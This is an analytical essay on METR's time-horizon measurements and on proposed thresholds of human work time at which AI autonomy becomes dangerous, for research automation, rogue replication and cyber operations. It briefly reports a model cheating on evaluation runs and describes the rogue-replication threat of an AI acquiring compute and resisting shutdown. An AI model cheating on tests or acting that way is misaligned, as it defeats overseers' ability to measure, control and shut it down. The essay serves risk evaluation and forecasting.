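# How long dangerous projects take human experts, and whether that can set a threshold for AI autonomy

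## What a duration threshold is and what it is meant to warn of

A duration threshold is the length of human expert work at which an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous. Suppose a harmful project takes a skilled person N hours. An AI agent (a language model that uses software tools and works through a task over many steps) may be able to carry out that project unaided once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person N hours. A developer or government that accepts this argument can choose N in advance, test agents as they appear, and tighten its safeguards when one reaches that threshold.

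Most of the measurements in this field come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses one person's working month, or 167 hours, as the milestone for its forecasts. The dangers it considers include AI systems that develop weapons of mass destruction, or that copy themselves and adapt outside human control.

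The "may" in the argument reflects considerable uncertainty. An agent that completes N-hour programming exercises could still fail at an N-hour project that involves using bank accounts and dealing with strangers who distrust it. The estimate of N could also be wrong, since hardly anyone has timed an expert on a project of this kind from start to finish.

### The dangerous projects

Automation of AI research is the danger closest to the developers' own work. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR defined it as AI systems speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with researchers without AI assistance, or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster). This acceleration could do harm indirectly, by causing or amplifying many other risks if someone stole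 the systems or a developer handled them carelessly.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach while engineers still have to read, correct and understand the AI's code. If this review takes a tenth of the time that writing the code would have taken, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold even if the AI writes instantly. METR thinks review probably takes more than a tenth, at least in some areas, so it interprets the definition as close to full automation of engineering with minimal oversight.

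Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to measure how much AI was already speeding up the company's work. They reported on 5 November that development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. A twofold speedup also does not put Anthropic a fifth of the way to METR's "tenfold" threshold, because the two figures measure different things. The Anthropic figure compares the pace of capability gains with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when researchers already had some AI help, while the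 tenfold level compares researchers who use AI with researchers who do not.

Rogue replication is METR's name for AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently from humans, and can keep others from shutting those resources down. Computing power costs money, which such a system would have to earn or steal. Earning it most resembles an ordinary human project, because people often start small online businesses. But METR expects a rogue system to face law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams, and to need much more reliability, in much more complex operations, than METR's coding tests require. METR also noted in 2025 that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems were making catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

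A multi-stage cyber operation involves getting into a network, gaining wider access inside it, and then stealing or damaging something there. METR's 2025 evaluation did not treat this as a separate threat model, and it excluded misuse by people. The skill still matters to METR's other concerns, since an agent that can break into computers could steal what it cannot buy. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, told his interviewer, Filan, that some of the threats METR worries about most depend on ability in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. He gave this as one reason METR draws its test tasks from those fields. Another was that a program can check whether code works far more easily than whether a short story is any good.

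METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also used a duration to judge risk. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the growth of OpenAI's models six months ahead and took the 97.5th percentile as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was less than AI research automation or rogue replication would require.

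That judgement puts N above 20 hours for both dangers but leaves open how far above. METR had found that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so it treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real ability. A short measured duration is therefore decent evidence that an agent cannot carry out the project, but a long one is much weaker evidence that it can.

### The time horizon and its formula

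Evaluators compare N with an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a suitable expert two hours.

One reason to measure ability in hours is that ordinary benchmarks cover a narrow band of difficulty, so they can't measure further improvement once models score near the top. Another is that difficulty for people is a poor guide to what agents can do. Rein pointed out that models could answer Mathematical Olympiad questions that very few people can, yet often failed at tasks slightly harder than booking a flight. The time a task takes people who already have the expertise might better reflect something like the number of actions it requires, though he called this an open question.

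Kwa and colleagues tested the idea on 170 tasks. One of the easiest takes three seconds: say which of four files is a shell script. In a task of just under an hour, the worker writes a program that converts data from one format to another after inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a financial backtesting tool. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, ran each AI agent about eight times on every task, and marked each run as a success or a failure. They then fitted this curve to each agent's results:

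success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, as the definition of h requires. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each agent has its own fitted values of β and h.

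With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula reduces to h/(h + t). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it predicts a success rate of 16/20, or 80%, on a four-hour task, so the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. On a task of one working month (167 hours), the predicted rate is 16/183, or about 9%. Real agents have a β near 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is six times shorter, β is about 0.77 and the predicted success rate on the month-long task rises to 14%.

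The threshold "can do a month of work" is incomplete unless it specifies a success rate. Under the formula, again with β = 1, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 167 hours to have a 50% chance of completing a month-long task, and one of 668 hours, or four working months, to have an 80% chance.

The 9% is an extrapolation far beyond the measured tasks. The longest task in the original set takes about 30 hours, less than a fifth of a 167-hour working month. In its Time Horizon 1.1 release, which enlarged the set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The formula also assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30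 minutes and followed close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. This is mildly reassuring for the formula at the longer end of the tested range, but it doesn't show whether the formula holds at 167 hours.

A model may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for a threshold because a harmful actor can try again. If ten attempts at a month-long project each had an independent 9% chance of success,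 there would be about a 60% chance that at least one succeeded. If success instead depended on the project as much as GPT-5's did on the task, retrying would help much less on some projects and be unnecessary on others.

### Hours of whose time

A 16-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it would take a human. People often misread it as meaning that the AI can run for 16 hours, or that its owner can leave it alone for that long.

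AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's tracker, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. Their total running time can also increase without the tasks getting harder. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one "agent workday", and by October 2026 its agents were completing 5.7 of these per researcher per day, according to a news report in Russian, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. These figures don't measure how long a task any one agent could complete.

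How long people leave an agent alone depends on them as well as on the agent. In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic compared METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans nearly five hours with how long Claude works uninterrupted in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Even the 99.9th-percentile stretch lasted about 42 minutes. In Claude Code, Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it, while METR's test allows no human interaction and has no real-world consequences.

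METR advises reading a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, starting without the knowledge of the codebase, organisation or problem that someone already on the project would have. The duration is one person's working time on a single coherent task. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits easily among many people.

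Records of real projects seldom give the t in the formula. Some give person-hours, the total hours worked by everyone involved, and others give calendar time, the time from start to end, including waiting. Three people who each work for one month spend 501 person-hours, but the project may take half a year if they have to wait for suppliers or test results. Either number equals t only if one person could have done the whole job without long pauses.

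### Where measured horizons stand

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reads METR's chart as showing that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, tasks of about 3 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and only tasks that a model fails can set an upper limit.

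In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported a result of roughly 16 hours for the model, though "at least 16 hours" is the safer reading. That exceeds the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected for April, but the projection covered only OpenAI's models and used the older task set.

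METR has evaluated newer models since, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and measurement has not become easier. METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

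Figures from inside OpenAI are lower. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting the same curve to the midpoints of the two bands puts the 50% point at a little over two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in real research. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but part of it may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix as the models improved.

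## The durations that have been proposed and the arguments for them

Proposals for N, the length of human work at which an AI's autonomy becomes dangerous, range from about half an hour to several working years. The people who proposed them judged what an AI could do once it could handle work of a given length, without timing anyone on a dangerous project. Much of their disagreement comes from what they mean by "handle".

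### Ngo's scale

Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing to describe AI ability in terms of human time, and they took their one-month milestone partly from him. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) suggested a continuous scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often treat as a line that an AI either has or hasn't crossed. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

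A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects or telling whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient, and a one-day AGI at developing a new app or negotiating a business deal. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in new fields, writing large software such as a new operating system, and making scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat them at "basically everything". Ngo stopped at one year because he thought that longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always split into parts that a worker can do without knowing the whole project.

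Ngo calls his reasons intuitions. Staying coherent over a long period is hard even for humans, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. Language models drift further from their training data the longer they work on something. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, which leaves developers with less data. These reasons suggest that AI will find long tasks harder than short ones, but they don't show that founding a company belongs at one month rather than one week or one year. Ngo cites no records of how long such tasks take people.

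His definition also sets how long the expert gets, but not how much work the expert has to finish. Read this way, the one-month list is less alarming than it looks. An expert given a month to write an operating system would produce a small, incomplete one, and a one-month AGI would only have to do better than that. Most scientists make no notable discovery in a given month, so a system could outperform most of them at research without making one either.

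Some readers of the post objected that a month of one kind of work can be very different from a month of another. One commenter had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. After a month or two of puzzling over it, this person could answer most design questions immediately, using concepts that existed nowhere on the internet. Summarising a 10,000-page book would also take someone about a month. The commenter thought that AI might soon manage the summary, but that language models would not be able to do the lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo replied that he did not expect AI to master all month-long tasks at the same time, only closer together than one would otherwise expect.

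Later experience suggests that the differences are large even within software. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on a class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. It had earlier expected a factor of about four. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would become 240 hours on the easily checked tasks, or almost a month and a half of work. If the estimate is right, AI has already passed the one-month mark on those tasks, but AI research has not been fully automated.

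Another commenter on Ngo's post proposed a much shorter threshold for AI research. This commenter argued that AIs will be automating large parts of AI research once they can do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks that take a person 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), and that the resulting speed-up will bring 10,000-second tasks within reach in less than a year. The commenter also expected skill at short tasks to generalise quickly to much longer ones with a little more training.

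On METR's chart, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes in 2025, well above the commenter's half hour, and AI research still depended on people. But the commenter requires success at nearly all half-hour tasks, including those whose results no program can check, while a 50% horizon requires success at about half of a set of software tasks. An AI that almost never failed at half-hour tasks could be very useful to a research team, because people could break larger projects into half-hour pieces.

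### METR's case for one working month

Kwa and colleagues wanted a milestone for forecasting when AI might produce large economic value on its own, and when it might be able to take catastrophic actions. They chose a one-month horizon, which they counted as 167 hours because people cannot work around the clock. Ngo had not converted his month into hours. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out that an AI capable of one-month tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society and perhaps be able to cause catastrophic harm. This is much weaker than claiming that the danger begins at 167 hours.

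They gave two reasons for choosing a month. One relies on Ngo's list. They write that a one-month AGI would necessarily exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. "Necessarily" is correct only because of how Ngo defined his scale, since if founding a startup is a one-month task, a one-month AGI beats most experts at it by definition. The argument therefore depends on whether an expert can do these things in about a month, a factual question that Ngo answered by intuition.

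An AI with a one-month horizon also differs from a one-month AGI. Ngo's system has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR tests only software and research tasks and requires success half the time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and argue that AI performance in different areas has tended to improve together, so a system with a 167-hour software horizon may be capable in general. That is plausible, but such a system could still be poor at selling, hiring or persuading investors, which are much of the work of founding a company.

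The other reason is that new hires begin to complete their onboarding and produce value at around one month, according to Kwa and colleagues. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to acquire context (what a worker knows about the particular codebase, organisation or problem) as an employee does. It could then take on work that depends on such knowledge as well as self-contained tasks. Context saves time. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it did.

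However, one month is only a rough figure for onboarding. The human resources article that Kwa and colleagues cite gives a range of a few weeks to more than a year, and they add that employees often start to produce value about midway through. If "a few weeks" means three, the midpoint could be anywhere from about 60 working hours to more than 1,000, a range that includes a month but also a fortnight and half a year.

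A more serious problem is that onboarding is about learning a job, while a time horizon measures whether an agent finishes a task. New employees read code, ask questions, get their mistakes corrected, and remember the lessons a month later. An AI agent might complete a month-long assignment with clear instructions and retain nothing from it. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo names continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, as one of the two limitations of current AI that he finds most plausible. He is not sure that AI systems need it to accelerate AI research dramatically.

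The ability to complete long projects overlaps with the ability to build up context. Anyone three weeks into building a large application relies on what they have learned about it so far, so an AI that regularly completes month-long projects must be able to build up context in some form. It is less clear why the time humans need to learn should set the figure for an AI. An agent can read a codebase far faster than a new employee can and might learn what it needs in an afternoon, or it might never learn the unwritten knowledge that employees pick up from one another.

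The onboarding argument also applies better to AI research than to rogue replication. An AI that automates research inside a company has to work with that company's code and plans. A rogue AI that starts an online business has no employer to learn from, and most of what it needs to know would be about a business it had built itself.

### Why METR judged 20 hours too short

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that agents with time horizons of up to 20 hours were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold and very unlikely to manage rogue replication.

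Tasks of this length can be quite modest. METR's examples include rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, writing an efficient solver for ultimate tic-tac-toe, and making a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. METR estimated that a skilled programmer would need more than 20 hours for each, and that over the following six months, AI systems would probably still fail such tasks more than half the time. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two of the example tasks, the stargazing program and a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had.

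METR also expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons. Agents would then fail more than one time in five at day-long tasks, such as developing an attack that fools an image classifier. Engineers would have to keep checking the agents' work, and a tenfold speed-up would leave them little time to do so.

Another reason came from a study METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even on short tasks. The AI models of the time had 50% horizons of about an hour. If models with one-hour horizons barely sped up real work, a tenfold speed-up from models with 20-hour horizons seemed unlikely. METR made a similar argument about rogue replication, since its tests don't include the investigators a rogue system would have to evade.

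The study covered early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. A better check is METR researchers' very rough estimate, made in 2026, of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. By then, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for one of Anthropic's models. A horizon of around 20 hours therefore seems to correspond to a speed-up far below tenfold, although the two speed-ups have different baselines.

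METR's reasons concern the reliability of agents and the gap between tests and real work, not the length of a dangerous project. They would apply to a 30-hour horizon almost as well as to a 20-hour one. So METR's judgement gives a minimum for N but no estimate of N itself. METR's tests also could not have measured a 20-hour horizon at the time. METR calculated that an imaginary agent that matched the best model's result on each task would score only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after removing seven tasks that looked faulty.

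The judgement also covered only six months of further development at OpenAI and assumed no sudden break in the trend. In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and the true value could well be above 20. Calling the best current models safe on these grounds would require a new argument about a longer horizon.

### The horizon that AI Futures requires for an automated coder

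AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a horizon to predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To predict when that will happen, the forecasters extend METR's trend, adjust it for expected changes in the pace of progress, and guess which horizon an automated coder would have.

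Kokotajlo's median guess for the horizon needed to replace the coders was three years at 80% reliability. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, although the time software projects take people had not changed. Presumably the model was more useful than he had expected at its horizon, so he concluded that a shorter horizon would be enough. His figure therefore depends on how test results translate into usefulness, and it can change whenever a new model appears.

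Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo adopted in the same update, this brings the automated coder forward by about six months. His median date moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the faster doubling time and new test results also brought it forward.

A requirement of a year or more makes more sense as an allowance for the difference between tests and jobs. To replace a whole staff, agents must do its longest and hardest work as well as the routine work, with no engineers left to catch mistakes. If agents do worse at real work than on clean test tasks, they may need a very long horizon on the tests before they can handle much shorter stretches of real work.

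Kokotajlo does not claim to know the size of that allowance. In the December 2025 description of the model, he wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take one of 100 years. He would rather have extrapolated coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers, but the data did not exist. By August 2026, AI Futures Project was giving uplift the most weight in its forecasts, partly because the group could say more clearly what uplift an automated coder would provide than what horizon it would have. However, the horizon is easier to measure.

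It is also unclear what a horizon this long means. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the person's job entirely alone. METR (2026) says there is no right answer, because its tasks include no back-and-forth with a human. Its tasks are also self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. This difference also counts against a one-month threshold, though less heavily.

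The forecast dates also depend on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the single parameter that controls this in the AI Futures model could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Even if everyone agreed on a one-year requirement, the date would still be very uncertain.

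### Early warning, danger and full automation

The table lists the main proposals from shortest to longest, counting a year as 12 working months of 167 hours.

| Proposal | Human time | Success required | What the figure marks | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Ngo's post, 2023 | 2,000 seconds (0.6 hours) | Nearly all relevant intellectual tasks | AI automating large parts of AI research | Skill at short tasks should generalise to long ones |
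| METR, November 2025 | More than 20 hours | 50% | AI research automation and rogue replication | Agents are unreliable and do worse at real work than on tests |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 167 hours | 50% | Large economic value and possible catastrophic actions | Ngo's list; onboarding of new employees |
| Ngo, one-month AGI, 2023 | About 167 hours | Beats most experts at most cognitive tasks | Startups, large software, discoveries | Intuition |
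| Ngo, one-year AGI, 2023 | About 2,000 hours | Beats most experts at most cognitive tasks | "Basically everything" | Intuition; longer projects split into parts |
| Kokotajlo at AI Futures Project, April 2026 | About 2,000 hours | 80% | Automated coder | Judgement, revised after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Kokotajlo's earlier figure | About 6,000 hours | 80% | Automated coder | Judgement |

Some proposed durations are short because they are meant to give early warning. Anthropic once used software tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint. A checkpoint is useful if it comes well before the danger, so the right length depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on N. If N is 167 hours and horizons double every four months, a warning at eight hours comes about a year and a half ahead, and one at two hours a little over two years ahead. If horizons double only every seven months, the eight-hour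 warning comes more than two and a half years ahead. Leading models crossed almost the whole two-to-eight-hour range in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the range no longer distinguishes one leading model from another.

METR's two figures concern the danger itself, and they are consistent with each other. METR thought both of its threats unlikely at 20 hours, while Kwa and colleagues could not rule out catastrophe at 167 hours. METR had made no judgement about the range between those levels, which spans a factor of more than eight. Neither figure is broken down by threat, even though automating a research company and running a hidden business might take quite different amounts of work. The table also has no separate proposal for a cyber operation.

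Kokotajlo's requirement is much longer because it marks full automation of a staff's work, so it resembles the role-based wording in some company frameworks. It is also more demanding than its length in hours suggests, because he asks for 80% reliability. At METR's ratio between 50% and 80% time horizons, one year at 80% corresponds to four to six years at 50%, or roughly 8,000 to 12,000 hours, which is about 50 to 70 times METR's working month.

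Yet METR and Kokotajlo are describing similar events, because an automated coder would provide the near-full automation of engineering that METR associates with a tenfold speed-up. If Kokotajlo is right about the horizon an automated coder needs, a one-month horizon would be an early warning of AI research automation, and METR's 20 hours would be a very cautious minimum. But he allows for enough error in his estimate that the danger could begin at one month.

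The duration chosen also affects when AI would reach the threshold. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach 167 hours (one month of work) in mid-2027 and 8,000 hours in spring 2029. AI Futures Project thinks the growth itself will accelerate, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If so, a developer that treated one month as its early warning would have less time to prepare than the roughly two years between those dates.

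## Timed human attempts at the same tasks

The people who proposed those thresholds did not time anyone. METR does time people on its test tasks, and it uses those times for t in its formula. Comparing an AI's horizon with a threshold of 167 hours makes sense only if both are measured in the same kind of hour.

### From an attempt to a task length

METR recruits contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and calls them baseliners. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience. METR tries to give them tasks in fields they know.

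Baseliners work in the same computer environment as the AI agents and generally get the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. It records their screens and audio so staff can check for cheating.

A program scores each result from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only those two scores. For the others, METR sets a target score that the baseliner tries to reach. METR counts an AI agent's run as a success only if the agent reaches the same target.

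METR then discards failed attempts and any that broke the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools. The task's length is the geometric mean of the remaining times, or the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 5. Kwa and colleagues say the geometric mean predicts AI performance better because completion times are roughly log-normal, with a few people taking several times longer than the rest. Rein told Filan that the team did not want those few to dominate. If a task has no successful attempts, a researcher estimates its length.

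The original paper used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR employees made 249 of them, on 66 tasks that take only seconds. The other 558 were attempts at longer tasks, and 286 of those succeeded. The paper has measured times for 148 of its 169 tasks and estimates for the other 21. This was a large effort for a benchmark, but 2,529 hours is only about 15 working months, enough for about 15 attempts at a month-long task.

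### HCAST and RE-Bench

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection METR built with Rein as lead. The original paper used 97 HCAST tasks, in 46 groups of similar tasks, with lengths from one minute to 30 hours. A short task is to find a fact on Wikipedia, and a long one might be to find and fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and often come with code, data or documentation. METR wanted the tasks to require useful skills rather than be as hard as possible, and it expects people with a few years of experience in the field to be able to solve most of them.

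RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) is METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks. Baseliners had eight hours to get the highest score they could, whereas HCAST measures how long people take to reach a set score. One RE-Bench task is to recover as much performance as possible from a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model). Another is to predict the best design for a large training experiment by running much smaller ones. METR gives every task a length of eight hours, and an AI agent passes if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

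The eight hours are therefore a time limit, and nobody measured how long it takes to reach the passing score. This design suits long tasks because even a poor attempt produces a usable score and the evaluator knows the cost in advance. An evaluator could give experts 167 hours each and compare their results with an AI's, which would be close to what Ngo meant by a one-month AGI. But a duration threshold depends on how long it takes to finish a dangerous project, which a fixed time limit does not measure.

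### Insiders and outsiders on the same code

Baseliners start without the context that experienced employees have, and Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment to measure how much this matters. They took five issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from one of METR's internal code repositories. The issues were real work for METR staff, and AI models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so there were six tasks.

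The researchers recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and asked contractors to attempt the same issues. They also ran the AI models GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1, usually five times per task. Maintainers graded the contractors' and models' work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before adding them to the project. They gave 1 to work they could add as it stood, 0.75 to work with trivial flaws, 0.25 to work that needed minor changes first, and 0 to work that needed a fundamental rewrite.

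| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
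| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from four tasks, each with one contractor time. Kwa and colleagues do not say how many people took part. The low end is also doubtful, because the maintainers could not accept the contractor's work on task 8 without changes. Under METR's usual rule, that attempt would count as a failure and its time would not be used. The other three ratios are between 14 and 19.

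The four tasks with contractor times were also all very short for the maintainers, and the only long task, at nearly four hours, has no contractor time. The contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on each of the four, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than like a multiplier. A project that takes a maintainer 167 hours would take a contractor perhaps 169 hours if the extra time is fixed, but 5 to 18 working months if it is a multiplier. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since a month-long project involves much more unfamiliar code than a five-minute fix, but four data points are too few to determine where.

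Kwa and colleagues also found that the contractors' times predicted the AI models' results better than the maintainers' times did. Under METR's formula with β = 1, o1's horizon of 39 minutes implies an average success rate on the four tasks of 83% using the maintainers' times and 31% using the contractors'. Its average score was 0.43. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two predictions are 79% and 25%, and the score was 0.36. For GPT-4o, they are 56% and 10%, and the score was 0.09. Scores include partial credit, so they are only roughly comparable with success rates, but all three were much closer to the predictions based on the contractors' times.

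This supports METR's advice to read its hours as the time a newcomer would need. But the contractors and the AI models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often did not know the tools and techniques that the code relied on, while the models knew them but had trouble working within a large existing codebase. For example, Task 11 required simple comments in ten files, and no model fully completed it in about 30 runs.

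The experiment is good evidence that context can change the recorded time for a small job more than tenfold. It is too small to provide a factor for converting insiders' hours to outsiders' hours, and a duration threshold for AI R&D automation may well need one. If a company finds that its engineers spend a month on a typical research project, that month is measured in insiders' hours, while METR reports horizons in outsiders' hours.

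### Skill, failures, pay and AI help

Skill also affects the times, though probably less than context in this experiment. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. But Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, who would be slower. "A human expert" could reasonably mean any of these people.

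Even within METR's pool, one person's time is only a rough guide to a task's length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For a nine-hour task, that range is three to 27 hours. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow the factor to about 1.7 if their errors are independent. The original paper averaged slightly fewer than four successes per timed HCAST task.

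Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in five and seven hours, and three give up after eight. METR would record 5.9 hours, although three of the five needed more than eight hours or could not do the task at all. The bias is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. A statistician could use survival analysis, a method from medical research, to treat each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent. Rein thought this would require more attempts per task than METR had.

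METR also left failures out because many of them seemed to come from causes that do not apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruption or lack of expertise in the field. Some came from METR's pay scheme, which rewarded successes and so encouraged contractors to guess quickly or abandon hard tasks for ones that paid better. When Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to the baseliners' results, counting failures, they got a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low, and they are probably right, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours by 2026 and was clearly not eight times as capable as a professional engineer.

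The choice of average matters less. METR estimates that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen tasks by about 25%. This would turn a horizon of 16 hours, METR's reading for Claude Mythos Preview, into roughly 20, the level METR had judged too short to be dangerous. The geometric mean is close to the time a typical person takes, while someone budgeting for many projects needs the ordinary mean, because the slow projects add the most to the total.

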